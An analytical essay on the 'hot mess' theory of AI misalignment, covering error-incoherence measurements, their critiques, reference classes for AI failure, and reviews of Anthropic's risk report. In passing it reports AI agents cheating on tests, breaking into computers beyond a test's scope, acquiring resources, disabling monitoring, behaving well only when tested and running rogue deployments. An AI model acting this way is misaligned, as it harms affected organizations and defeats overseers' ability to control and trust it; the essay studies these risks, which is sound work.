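The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in his essay *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment* (2023) that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. Many arguments about superintelligent AI assume instead that a smarter system will pursue a single goal more consistently. Sohl-Dickstein doubts this because humans, who seem to be the smartest animals, keep changing their goals and sabotaging themselves. When language models misbehave, they are also almost never pursuing a clear goal in place of their instructions, and small changes in wording, or chance, can make them do something else.

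He tested this with a survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, famous humans and organizations. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal explains what each one does. None of them knew the hypothesis. In every category, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

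This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges. The raters were a small group of his acquaintances with similar backgrounds, and they often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. People may also rate a crow as less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understand fewer of the crow's actions.

A less coherent agent can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests effectiveness is roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80 percent of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8. One with a capability of 100 that applies only 30 percent coherently has an effectiveness of 30. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to Sohl-Dickstein's essay, argues that we should ask how much a system influences its surroundings instead of how coherent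 it is.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. The group, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, did the work in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They used a standard result in statistics, which splits a model's average squared error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

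Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and their average.

Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 2 has an average squared error of 4, and so does a model that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half. The first model's error is all bias because its answer never varies, while the second model's error is all variance because its answers average to 0.

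The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For a set of questions, they add up the variance and divide it by the total error:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}$$

| Model's answers when the right answer is 0 | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| +2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
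| 1 or 3, equally often | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| +0.1 or −0.1, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

The last model is almost perfect but has the highest possible error-incoherence, because the measure describes what kind of errors a model makes and not how large or frequent they are.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The models answered hard multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and general knowledge questions from MMLU. They also tried to fix bugs in real software and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. For multiple-choice answers, they used a logarithmic version of the same split, and for code, they recorded which of a task's automatic tests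 each attempt passed.

Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but the reduction was much smaller than the increase seen in longer attempts.

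Error-incoherence did not vary consistently with model size. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably. But these models always chose their most probable output, so their variance came from starting each run at a different point, not from randomness. A run repeated from the same point would produce exactly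 the same error.

Averaging several attempts lowered error-incoherence, as expected mathematically. If the correct answer is 0 and a model answers +2 or −2 equally often, the average of four independent answers has a variance of 1 instead of 4. Averaging does not help if the model always answers 2. It is also often impractical for agents, because actions such as deleting a database cannot be averaged.

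Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals that nobody trained it to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

The researchers add an important caveat to this conclusion. They divide bias into how far the model deviates from its training objective and how far that objective deviates from what people intended. Their tasks had little of the second kind, because a correct answer or a passed test was very close to what they wanted. When developers specify an objective badly, the second kind remains even as a more capable model eliminates the rest of its error.

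Suppose people want a model to answer 0, but training rewards it for answering 2. A less capable model whose answers average 2 with a variance of 4 has a mean squared error of 8, half of it from variance. A more capable model with the same average and a variance of 0.04 has a mean squared error of 4.04. Only about 1 percent of that error comes from variance, and the rest comes from consistently answering about 2 instead of 0.

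A billing agent that training had rewarded for short lists could fail in this way. Hägele and colleagues therefore want more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. Their experiments are compatible with many goal-directed failures like the billing agent's. The evidence counts mainly against a capable model acquiring a consistent goal that nobody rewarded. Even that can happen in a simple system, such as the CoinRun agent that kept running to the right past the coin.

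### Criticisms and replies

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, argued that the researchers had emphasized the results that suited their theory, since larger models were equally or more coherent in most of their experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three comparisons between intelligence and how incoherent the errors were showed a clear positive relationship. But those two were the survey and the small models imitating an optimizer, and the comparison that used real language models gave a mixed result.

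RobertM also objected that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks ability. The small imitation models missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path, not because they had a different goal. The billing program's error is also all bias, though nothing steered the program towards failure, so low error-incoherence is poor evidence of a goal.

In his post, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answers that this would be a much better position, because any unwanted goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time. He also rejects the charge that the study assumes away deceptive models, arguing that a model secretly working towards one outcome would achieve it consistently, so its failures would be mostly bias. This is true only if the failures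 appear in the data. If a model behaved well whenever it recognized a test, the researchers would measure only its unintended errors.

Another member of the team made the most important concession in a reply to RobertM's post, writing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team had not studied whether a model's errors within one run are related. The team member also agreed that some of the team's writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", and Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the hastily written blog post.

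In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Kinne (2026) accepts the study's finding that errors become more varied on hard tasks but denies that regulators can conclude much from it. She is most worried about "epistemic drift", in which a system stays consistent and passes its checks while its outputs gradually depart from reality. She thinks that splitting errors into bias and variance cannot detect this. But drift would count as bias wherever there was an up-to-date correct answer to compare with. Her objection is stronger for systems in use, where there is often no such answer.

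Kinne's main example is less convincing. She cites a study of AI medical devices in which 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorization. Recalls that early suggest flaws the devices had from the start more than they suggest gradual drift.

### Re-measuring the same data

In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more specific problem with the results on model size. When each attempt at a multiple-choice question gives a single letter, error-incoherence is roughly

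$$\frac{\text{attempts that differ from the model's usual answer}}{\text{attempts that are wrong}}$$

If a model's usual answer is right, every wrong attempt differs from it. A model that answers a question correctly eight times out of nine therefore has an error-incoherence of 100 percent. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once has an error-incoherence of 12.5 percent.

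Measuring incoherence as a share of a model's errors can make a larger model look less coherent when it is actually steadier. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them and gets each of the others right eight times. It is wrong 60 times and departs from its usual answer 10 times, so its error-incoherence is about 17 percent. A larger model gets the first five questions right every time and each of the others right nine times. It is wrong 5 times, all of them departures from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 100 percent, even though it changes its answer half as often as the small model.

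Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two attempts disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The results for GPQA were similar. Larger models give inconsistent answers less often, even if a larger share of their remaining errors are on questions they usually get right.

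This criticism applies less to the finding about length. Models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, which by itself would tend to lower the ratio, but the ratio rose. How much of the rise comes from the models rather than from the questions is still unclear, because some questions may allow a long argument for several different answers but a short argument for only one.

Graham and colleagues also point out that a coherent model can vary its answers because a prompt is ambiguous, as "clear the overdue list" is, or because the model is indifferent between the options. They wrote 175 clear questions on which a model should have a settled view, such as whether someone who has had four beers can drive home, and asked each one 20 times. Leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged only about 1.06 incompatible positions per question. This shows that the models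 are steady on clear questions, but it doesn't show whether they are consistent when they fail.

Models that researchers had deliberately trained on narrow bad behaviour were much less consistent. One that had learned to write insecure code gave conflicting answers about its motives, sometimes citing a desire for maximum power and sometimes claiming to break rules to make the world better. This partly supports the hot mess theory, since the training did not produce a single stable set of bad goals. But developers train commercial agents on much broader data, and when Graham and colleagues mixed harmless examples into the training of two other models, most of the contradictions disappeared.

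### Differences between runs and direction within a run

In the earlier example, a model answers +2 or −2 equally often. These numbers could also be the places where an agent finishes a long task. One agent might drift and end up at either place by accident. Another might pick one of the two at the start and steer back towards it whenever something pushes it away. Both have an error-incoherence of 100 percent, although only the second pursues an outcome.

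The total variance between runs can be written as

$$\text{variance} = \text{variance of the aims} + \text{average variance around each aim}$$

The drifting agent's variance is all noise because it has no aims, while the steering agent's variance comes almost entirely from choosing a different aim each time. Hägele and colleagues mostly recorded how each attempt ended, so they could not separate these two sources of variance. To do so, a researcher would have to block an agent partway through a run and see whether it found another way to reach the same result, as many agents did when they met ordinary errors.

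The billing agent's errors could therefore be scattered across runs and still be goal-directed within a run. In one run it might interpret its instructions as a request for payments and keep phoning customers. In another it might aim for a short list and look for a way past every block. Knowing that the first run went well doesn't help the manager deal with the second.

Whether results count as the same also depends on what researchers record. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistency of outcome from consistency of the path an agent takes. If half the runs cancel debts and the other half change due dates, but the resulting lists are equally short, researchers would find a lot of variance in the paths and none in the length of the list.

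Consistency on one task also does not show that an agent has a lasting objective. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that an agent can behave consistently when it repeats a single task but use unrelated strategies on different tasks. If an agent kept its own goal across billing and payroll tasks, its behavior would probably show some consistency across both.

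*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares what agents from 11 model families did across repeated runs. On tasks where an agent sometimes succeeded, its use of tools varied most, and failed runs gradually departed from the methods that successful runs shared. On tasks where it always failed, it went wrong in more consistent ways. Errors may therefore be most scattered near the limit of what an agent can do and more consistent beyond it.

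*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines 2,518 runs in software, computer use and science. Agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely noticed it themselves, so errors within a run can be closely related. This differs from steering towards harm. An agent that misreads a date and builds a week of work on it persists in the mistake because nothing has revealed it.

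### Many runs at once

Variance between runs lowers one kind of risk, that many copies of a model will push in the same direction. If 10,000 runs each move a quantity by 2 in the same direction, the total change is 20,000. If each run moves it up or down by 2 at random, the total change is typically only about 200. Copies with different aims would also find it hard to cooperate on a plan that took weeks and needed all of them.

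Sohl-Dickstein's claim that unwanted goals would also vary over time has less support. His evidence is that longer runs end in more varied ways. But the same pattern would appear if each agent chose an aim early and kept to it, and longer tasks offered more aims to choose from.

Harm often adds up even when the errors point in different directions. If one run wrongly charges a customer €100 and another wrongly cancels a different customer's €100 debt, the company's total is correct but two accounts are wrong. Similarly, if ten thousand agents each damaged a different database, the damage would not cancel out.

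Error-incoherence is also a poor guide to rare but serious behaviour. Suppose that an agent does something harmful in a share $q$ of its runs, and count each such run as an error of 1. The average error is $q$, the squared bias is $q^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$, so

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{q(1-q)}{q} = 1-q$$

If an agent tries to disable its monitoring in 1 percent of runs, its error-incoherence is 99 percent, no matter how skilfully and persistently it tries in those runs. A company that ran it 10,000 times would face about 100 attempts.

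Runs of the same model can fail in the same way much of the time when they face the same pressures. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in 35 scenarios designed to tempt them into acting against their developers' or users' wishes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 62.1 percent of samples on average and in 84.6 percent under the worst conditions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. These rates would not apply to everyday work, since the scenarios combined a threat to the model with an opportunity to misbehave.

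Copies of a model can also act alike because people give them all the same task. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were all looking for the answers to the same test, so they did not need a shared secret goal.

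## Choosing a reference class for a competent but mistaken agent

Estimates from Anthropic's published figures of how often its models break into computers without permission depend heavily on which runs are counted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. It then found a fourth that this search had missed, widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds, and found no others as severe. If each break-in counts once, the rate is about one in 47,000 records for the first search and one in 120 million for the wider one.

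A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute gives a far higher figure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five. The three figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the institute deliberately left the internet connected and "unsanctioned actions" covers more than break-ins. Someone about to give an agent internet access would still have to decide which figure is the best guide.

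A reference class is the set of past cases people use to estimate how likely or how large a new event will be. Every event belongs to many such classes, and the frequencies can differ between them, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both could be true, and an Englishman with tuberculosis could not use either figure alone to decide whether to go. Cases of Englishmen with tuberculosis who went would be more relevant, but there may be too few to give a reliable frequency. For AI, the class that fits best would be powerful agents that competently pursue a mistaken objective, and it has hardly any members.

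Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises on every major interpretation of probability, including those that do not define it as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still needs a reason to hold one degree of belief rather than another. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs. Statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does, but *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* concludes that they cannot solve it for an individual case.

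### Causes that explain a record

One reasonable test of a reference class is whether the causes that produced its record also apply to the new case. An insurer's accident figures are a good guide to the risk of another ordinary driver, who has similar reflexes and uses the same roads, but a poor one for a driver fleeing the police, even in the same model of car.

Software failures have usually stayed small because the effects of errors tend to fade, and because a crashed program does not look for another way to finish its task, does not resist repair and seldom has much power. If any of these conditions changes, the record of past failures, though accurate, may no longer apply to new ones. The table compares five candidate reference classes with a competent but mistaken agent on these four features.

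| Class | How errors spread | Tries new routes when blocked | Resists repair | Power it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing programs | Usually little, but many machines can share a fault | No | No | Set by permissions, usually small |
| Automated control systems | Through the equipment they control | Only built-in backups | No, though they can mask a fault | Fixed, sometimes large |
| Mistakes by human professionals | Slowly, and colleagues catch many | Yes, towards the right goal | Seldom, once they see the error | One person's authority |
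| Employees pursuing the wrong target | Through shared incentives | Yes | Often, by concealment | One person's authority |
| Pathogens and computer worms | By copying, sometimes very widely | By selection, or as the author wrote | Sometimes, in the same ways | Grows with the number of copies |
| Competent but mistaken agent | Depends on its access and number of copies | Yes, within one task | Depends on its objective and the chance of success | What people grant it, possibly more |

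Crashing programs have by far the longest record. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine computer incidents that made the news between 12 and 17 November 2026, at organizations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. According to the press reports, none involved an attack. Someone who put AI failures in this class would expect many of them, mostly noticed quickly and repaired within days. The class is a good guide to how often agents will encounter such errors, but Jha and colleagues' experiment showed that it predicts poorly what the agents do next.

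Automated control systems can also hide failures. On 17 September 1991, air traffic controllers around New York lost radar feeds, radios and automated links at the same moment, and airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights. *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control* (Horn, 2026) traces the outage to a telephone building whose rectifiers, which convert mains power for the equipment, had shut down more than six hours earlier. Batteries took over and kept the voltage steady until they ran out. The main and backup lines all depended on the same room. The batteries worked as intended, which masked the fault. An agent that quietly works around a broken component could mask a fault in the same way. But the batteries could only supply power until they were empty, whereas an agent told to keep the lines running might then look for more power, for example by disconnecting other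 customers.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind argued that AI mistakes rarely do severe harm, partly by comparing AI systems to human professionals. If this reference class fits, we would expect frequent small errors that colleagues mostly catch and the person responsible helps to correct. The comparison assumes that the objective is right and only a belief or an action is wrong, as when a doctor who wants the patient to recover prescribes the wrong dose. It also assumes that a second opinion is fairly independent, but language models share many of their mistakes.

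An employee with the wrong target is closer to the billing agent. If the company had paid a clerk a bonus for every name that left the overdue list, the clerk might have started moving due dates, kept doing it for months because the figures looked good, and told no one. We would therefore expect failures that break rules, stay mostly within the job and come to light in an audit. I would not expect the clerk to take over the company, mostly because the clerk fears dismissal, cares about other things, has limited working hours and cannot make copies of themselves. Some of these limits may also apply to an AI agent, but someone has to check each one.

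Pathogens and computer worms are a suitable reference class for failures in which an agent copies itself or passes errors to other agents. Most outbreaks die out but a few reach almost everywhere, so the average outbreak is a poor guide to the worst case. Carlsmith thought pathogens resembled power-seeking AI more than nuclear contamination did, and the Morris worm spread far without any plan. The class is a poor fit for a single agent on a single account. It also leaves out foresight, since a virus cannot learn of a planned vaccine and prepare for it.

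No other row matches the last one, but an estimate can combine several rows. It can use crashing programs for how often something goes wrong, the misdirected clerk for what an agent does within its job, and worms for how far the damage spreads. This is more work than choosing one class, and each part needs its own evidence.

### The case for ordinary engineering

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for treating AI failures as engineering and organizational failures. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They define misalignment much as other writers do, but disagree with many of them about what happens to misaligned systems.

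"AI as Normal Technology" mainly argues that organizations give a system important decisions only after it has performed well on less important ones. Its example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. The paper also cites self-driving cars as evidence that carelessness hurts companies. Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, while Waymo, which the paper describes as the most cautious, leads the market.

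Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many defences work regardless of why a system misbehaves. A bank that requires two people to approve a large transfer is protected against a thief, a typing error and a misaligned agent. They call deception, in which a system behaves well only under test, "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

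Screening works only if the tests resemble later use. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its makers tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer in testing but was no help in practice. This happened even though the tool was not trying to pass its tests, and an agent that recognized when it was being tested would be harder to screen.

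The 2026 incidents tested the argument more directly. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They still see the incidents as primarily a security problem, and say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also think events support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce.

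These concessions matter because the original argument depended on what companies would do. If companies skip the precautions, the record of industries that took them is a weaker guide. Continuity also has to hold each time. The agents' failure to hide their tracks may reflect their limited capabilities in 2026, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that controlling more capable agents will take new research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control without alignment can be enough.

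Narayanan and Kapoor say there is "no useful reference class" from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. This is compatible with their calling AI normal technology, although that may look like choosing a reference class. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that the core of their thesis is a view of cause and effect between AI and society, not a forecast of particular impacts. Their comparison with electricity therefore supports claims about how organizations adopt and correct a technology. It does not support the claim that AI failures will be as rare or as small as past software failures, and they do not make that claim.

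Some critics think the comparison with electricity is aimed at the wrong question. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Electricity could be a poor guide to that question even if it is a fair guide to the labour market.

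### The case that past software cannot teach this lesson

In February 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and four co-writers published a statement of their position, *The Problem*, on the institute's website (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in September. *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that an AI system far beyond it would very likely behave in a goal-oriented way and pursue the wrong goals, and that building one would be lethally dangerous. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if such a system is built with anything like current methods.

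Their argument about ability bears most directly on past failures. They write that AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals at the board game Go to never losing to the strongest. A professional who had studied every earlier game between people and machines would have learned how weaker programs lose, but little about how to beat the new one.

Every software failure that engineers have investigated and fixed happened in a system that could not stop them from fixing it. The record therefore contains no failures of the kind that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, and it would look the same whether or not such failures were possible. Better record-keeping would not help, because people can record only the failures they survive.

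*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, describes the summer's incidents at OpenAI as groups of agents coordinating to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. No crashing program has done that. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the same incidents as cases in which people caught the agents early. They disagree mainly about whether the next, more capable agents' misbehavior will also become visible while they can do little harm.

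The argument is a strong warning against relying on the record of old software, but it gives weaker support to a prediction of extinction, because an uninformative record does not show that the risk is high. That conclusion has to come from the claims about goals. Gallow, Thorstad and Tarsney found that an agent's reason to resist people can be small or large, depending on what else it values and what it could gain. *The Problem* is also about systems that surpass people in every field, so its claims may be right about those systems and still overstate the danger from a billing agent.

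### Mixing two classes

Someone unsure which class applies can give some weight to each. Suppose that a failure exceeds some threshold of harm with a probability of one in a million if AI failures belong with past software, and one in a hundred if they belong with competent, mistaken agents. These numbers are illustrative. With 5 percent credence in the second possibility, the overall probability is

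$$0.95 \times 10^{-6} + 0.05 \times 10^{-2} \approx 0.0005$$

This is about 500 times the software figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility the person thinks is unlikely. For that possibility to contribute less than the software class, they would have to lower their credence in it to about one in ten thousand. Few people could justify that much confidence in a choice of reference class.

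The obvious objection is that competent, mistaken agents have no track record, so the one in a hundred is a guess. The answer changes almost in proportion to it:

| Assumed probability for mistaken agents | Overall probability at 5% credence | Multiple of the software figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0005 | About 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000006 | About 6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |

Narayanan and Kapoor make a general form of this objection. They note that forecasters' estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, and they think such numbers are too poorly grounded to guide policy. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid either would hit or would not, and further measurements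 settled which. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is much more worried about losing control of AI but agrees that the science is immature. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

The objection rules out claiming that the risk is 0.0005. It doesn't support the one-in-a-million figure either, because that figure also rests on a guess that software is the right reference class. The 2 percent estimate for the asteroid was useful even though later measurements replaced it, because it gave astronomers a reason to keep measuring.

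Failures that stayed below the threshold should lower the 5 percent credence in the one-in-a-hundred hypothesis only if the agents could have exceeded it. Suppose a thousand independent failures by such agents all stayed below the threshold. The chance of this on the one-in-a-hundred hypothesis would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, and the credence would fall to about two in a million. If the agents were too weak, or had access to nothing important, they would have stayed below the threshold on either hypothesis, and the credence should remain at 5 percent.

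### Three meanings of "differ in kind"

The claim that bugs and goal-directed failures differ in kind can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

People who say the failures differ in kind may mean that in a goal-directed failure, something selected the harmful outcome or step because it served an objective, while in a crash nothing did. Both can occur in one incident. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relates a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin about a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back. Calvin objected that the letter told Congress to see the break-ins by Anthropic's models as a consequence of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. A false belief might explain part of their behavior, since the testers had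 told them they were in a simulation.

Or they may mean that a continuous scale has a threshold. Cascades with reproduction numbers of 0.98 and 1.02 are the same kind of process, but only the second can keep growing. For agents, the threshold might be the point where they get past safeguards faster than people notice their attempts. Their ability could increase smoothly up to that point, and the consequences could still change abruptly there.

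Finally, they may mean that the failures need different safeguards. An agent that keeps trying after each refusal needs alarms that end the run as well as checks that block single actions. But failures can need different safeguards without differing in nature. A company has to isolate machines infected by a worm but not a machine whose billing program stopped on a bad date, even though neither program has a goal.

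Much of the apparent conflict between the two camps comes from using "differ in kind" in different senses. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends mainly on a threshold beyond which people can no longer correct their mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, but they accept a difference in safeguards, since controlling agents takes more than thirty-year-old security methods. Someone could consistently hold that the billing agent's failure differs in nature from a crash, that no threshold is near, and that tighter permissions and better alarms are enough for now.

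### Why METR judged the present risk low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. One supporting claim used earlier Anthropic models as a reference class. Experience with them, the report said, suggested that the current models were unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both unknown and present across many situations. The report also listed as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier models a poor guide.

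METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

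Why the risk is low matters for anyone extrapolating from past incidents. Roughly, for a single run,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose one company's agents attempt something catastrophic in one run in a thousand but succeed in only one attempt in ten thousand. Another company's agents attempt it in one run in ten million and always succeed. Both companies have about one catastrophe per ten million runs, and both would probably get through a million runs without one. If better models raised the first company's success rate to one half, its risk would rise 5,000 times, to one in two thousand runs, even though its agents were no more inclined to try. The second company's risk would not change. On METR's account, Anthropic's position in July was more like the first company's, at least in that its agents' weakness did more than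 their good behaviour to keep the risk down.

That protection may not last long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. In a separate review of the same Anthropic report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, says that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

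Past incidents are therefore better evidence of how often agents attempt harmful actions than of how much harm later attempts will do. The nine runs in the UK institute's test and the meltdowns that Jha and colleagues recorded are useful evidence even where the damage was small. In a million runs, the first company in the example would have had about a thousand failed attempts and the second probably none, so counting attempts would distinguish the companies long before counting catastrophes would. But the count is accurate only if monitoring catches the attempts. Examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and Anthropic's first search for break-ins had missed one of the four.
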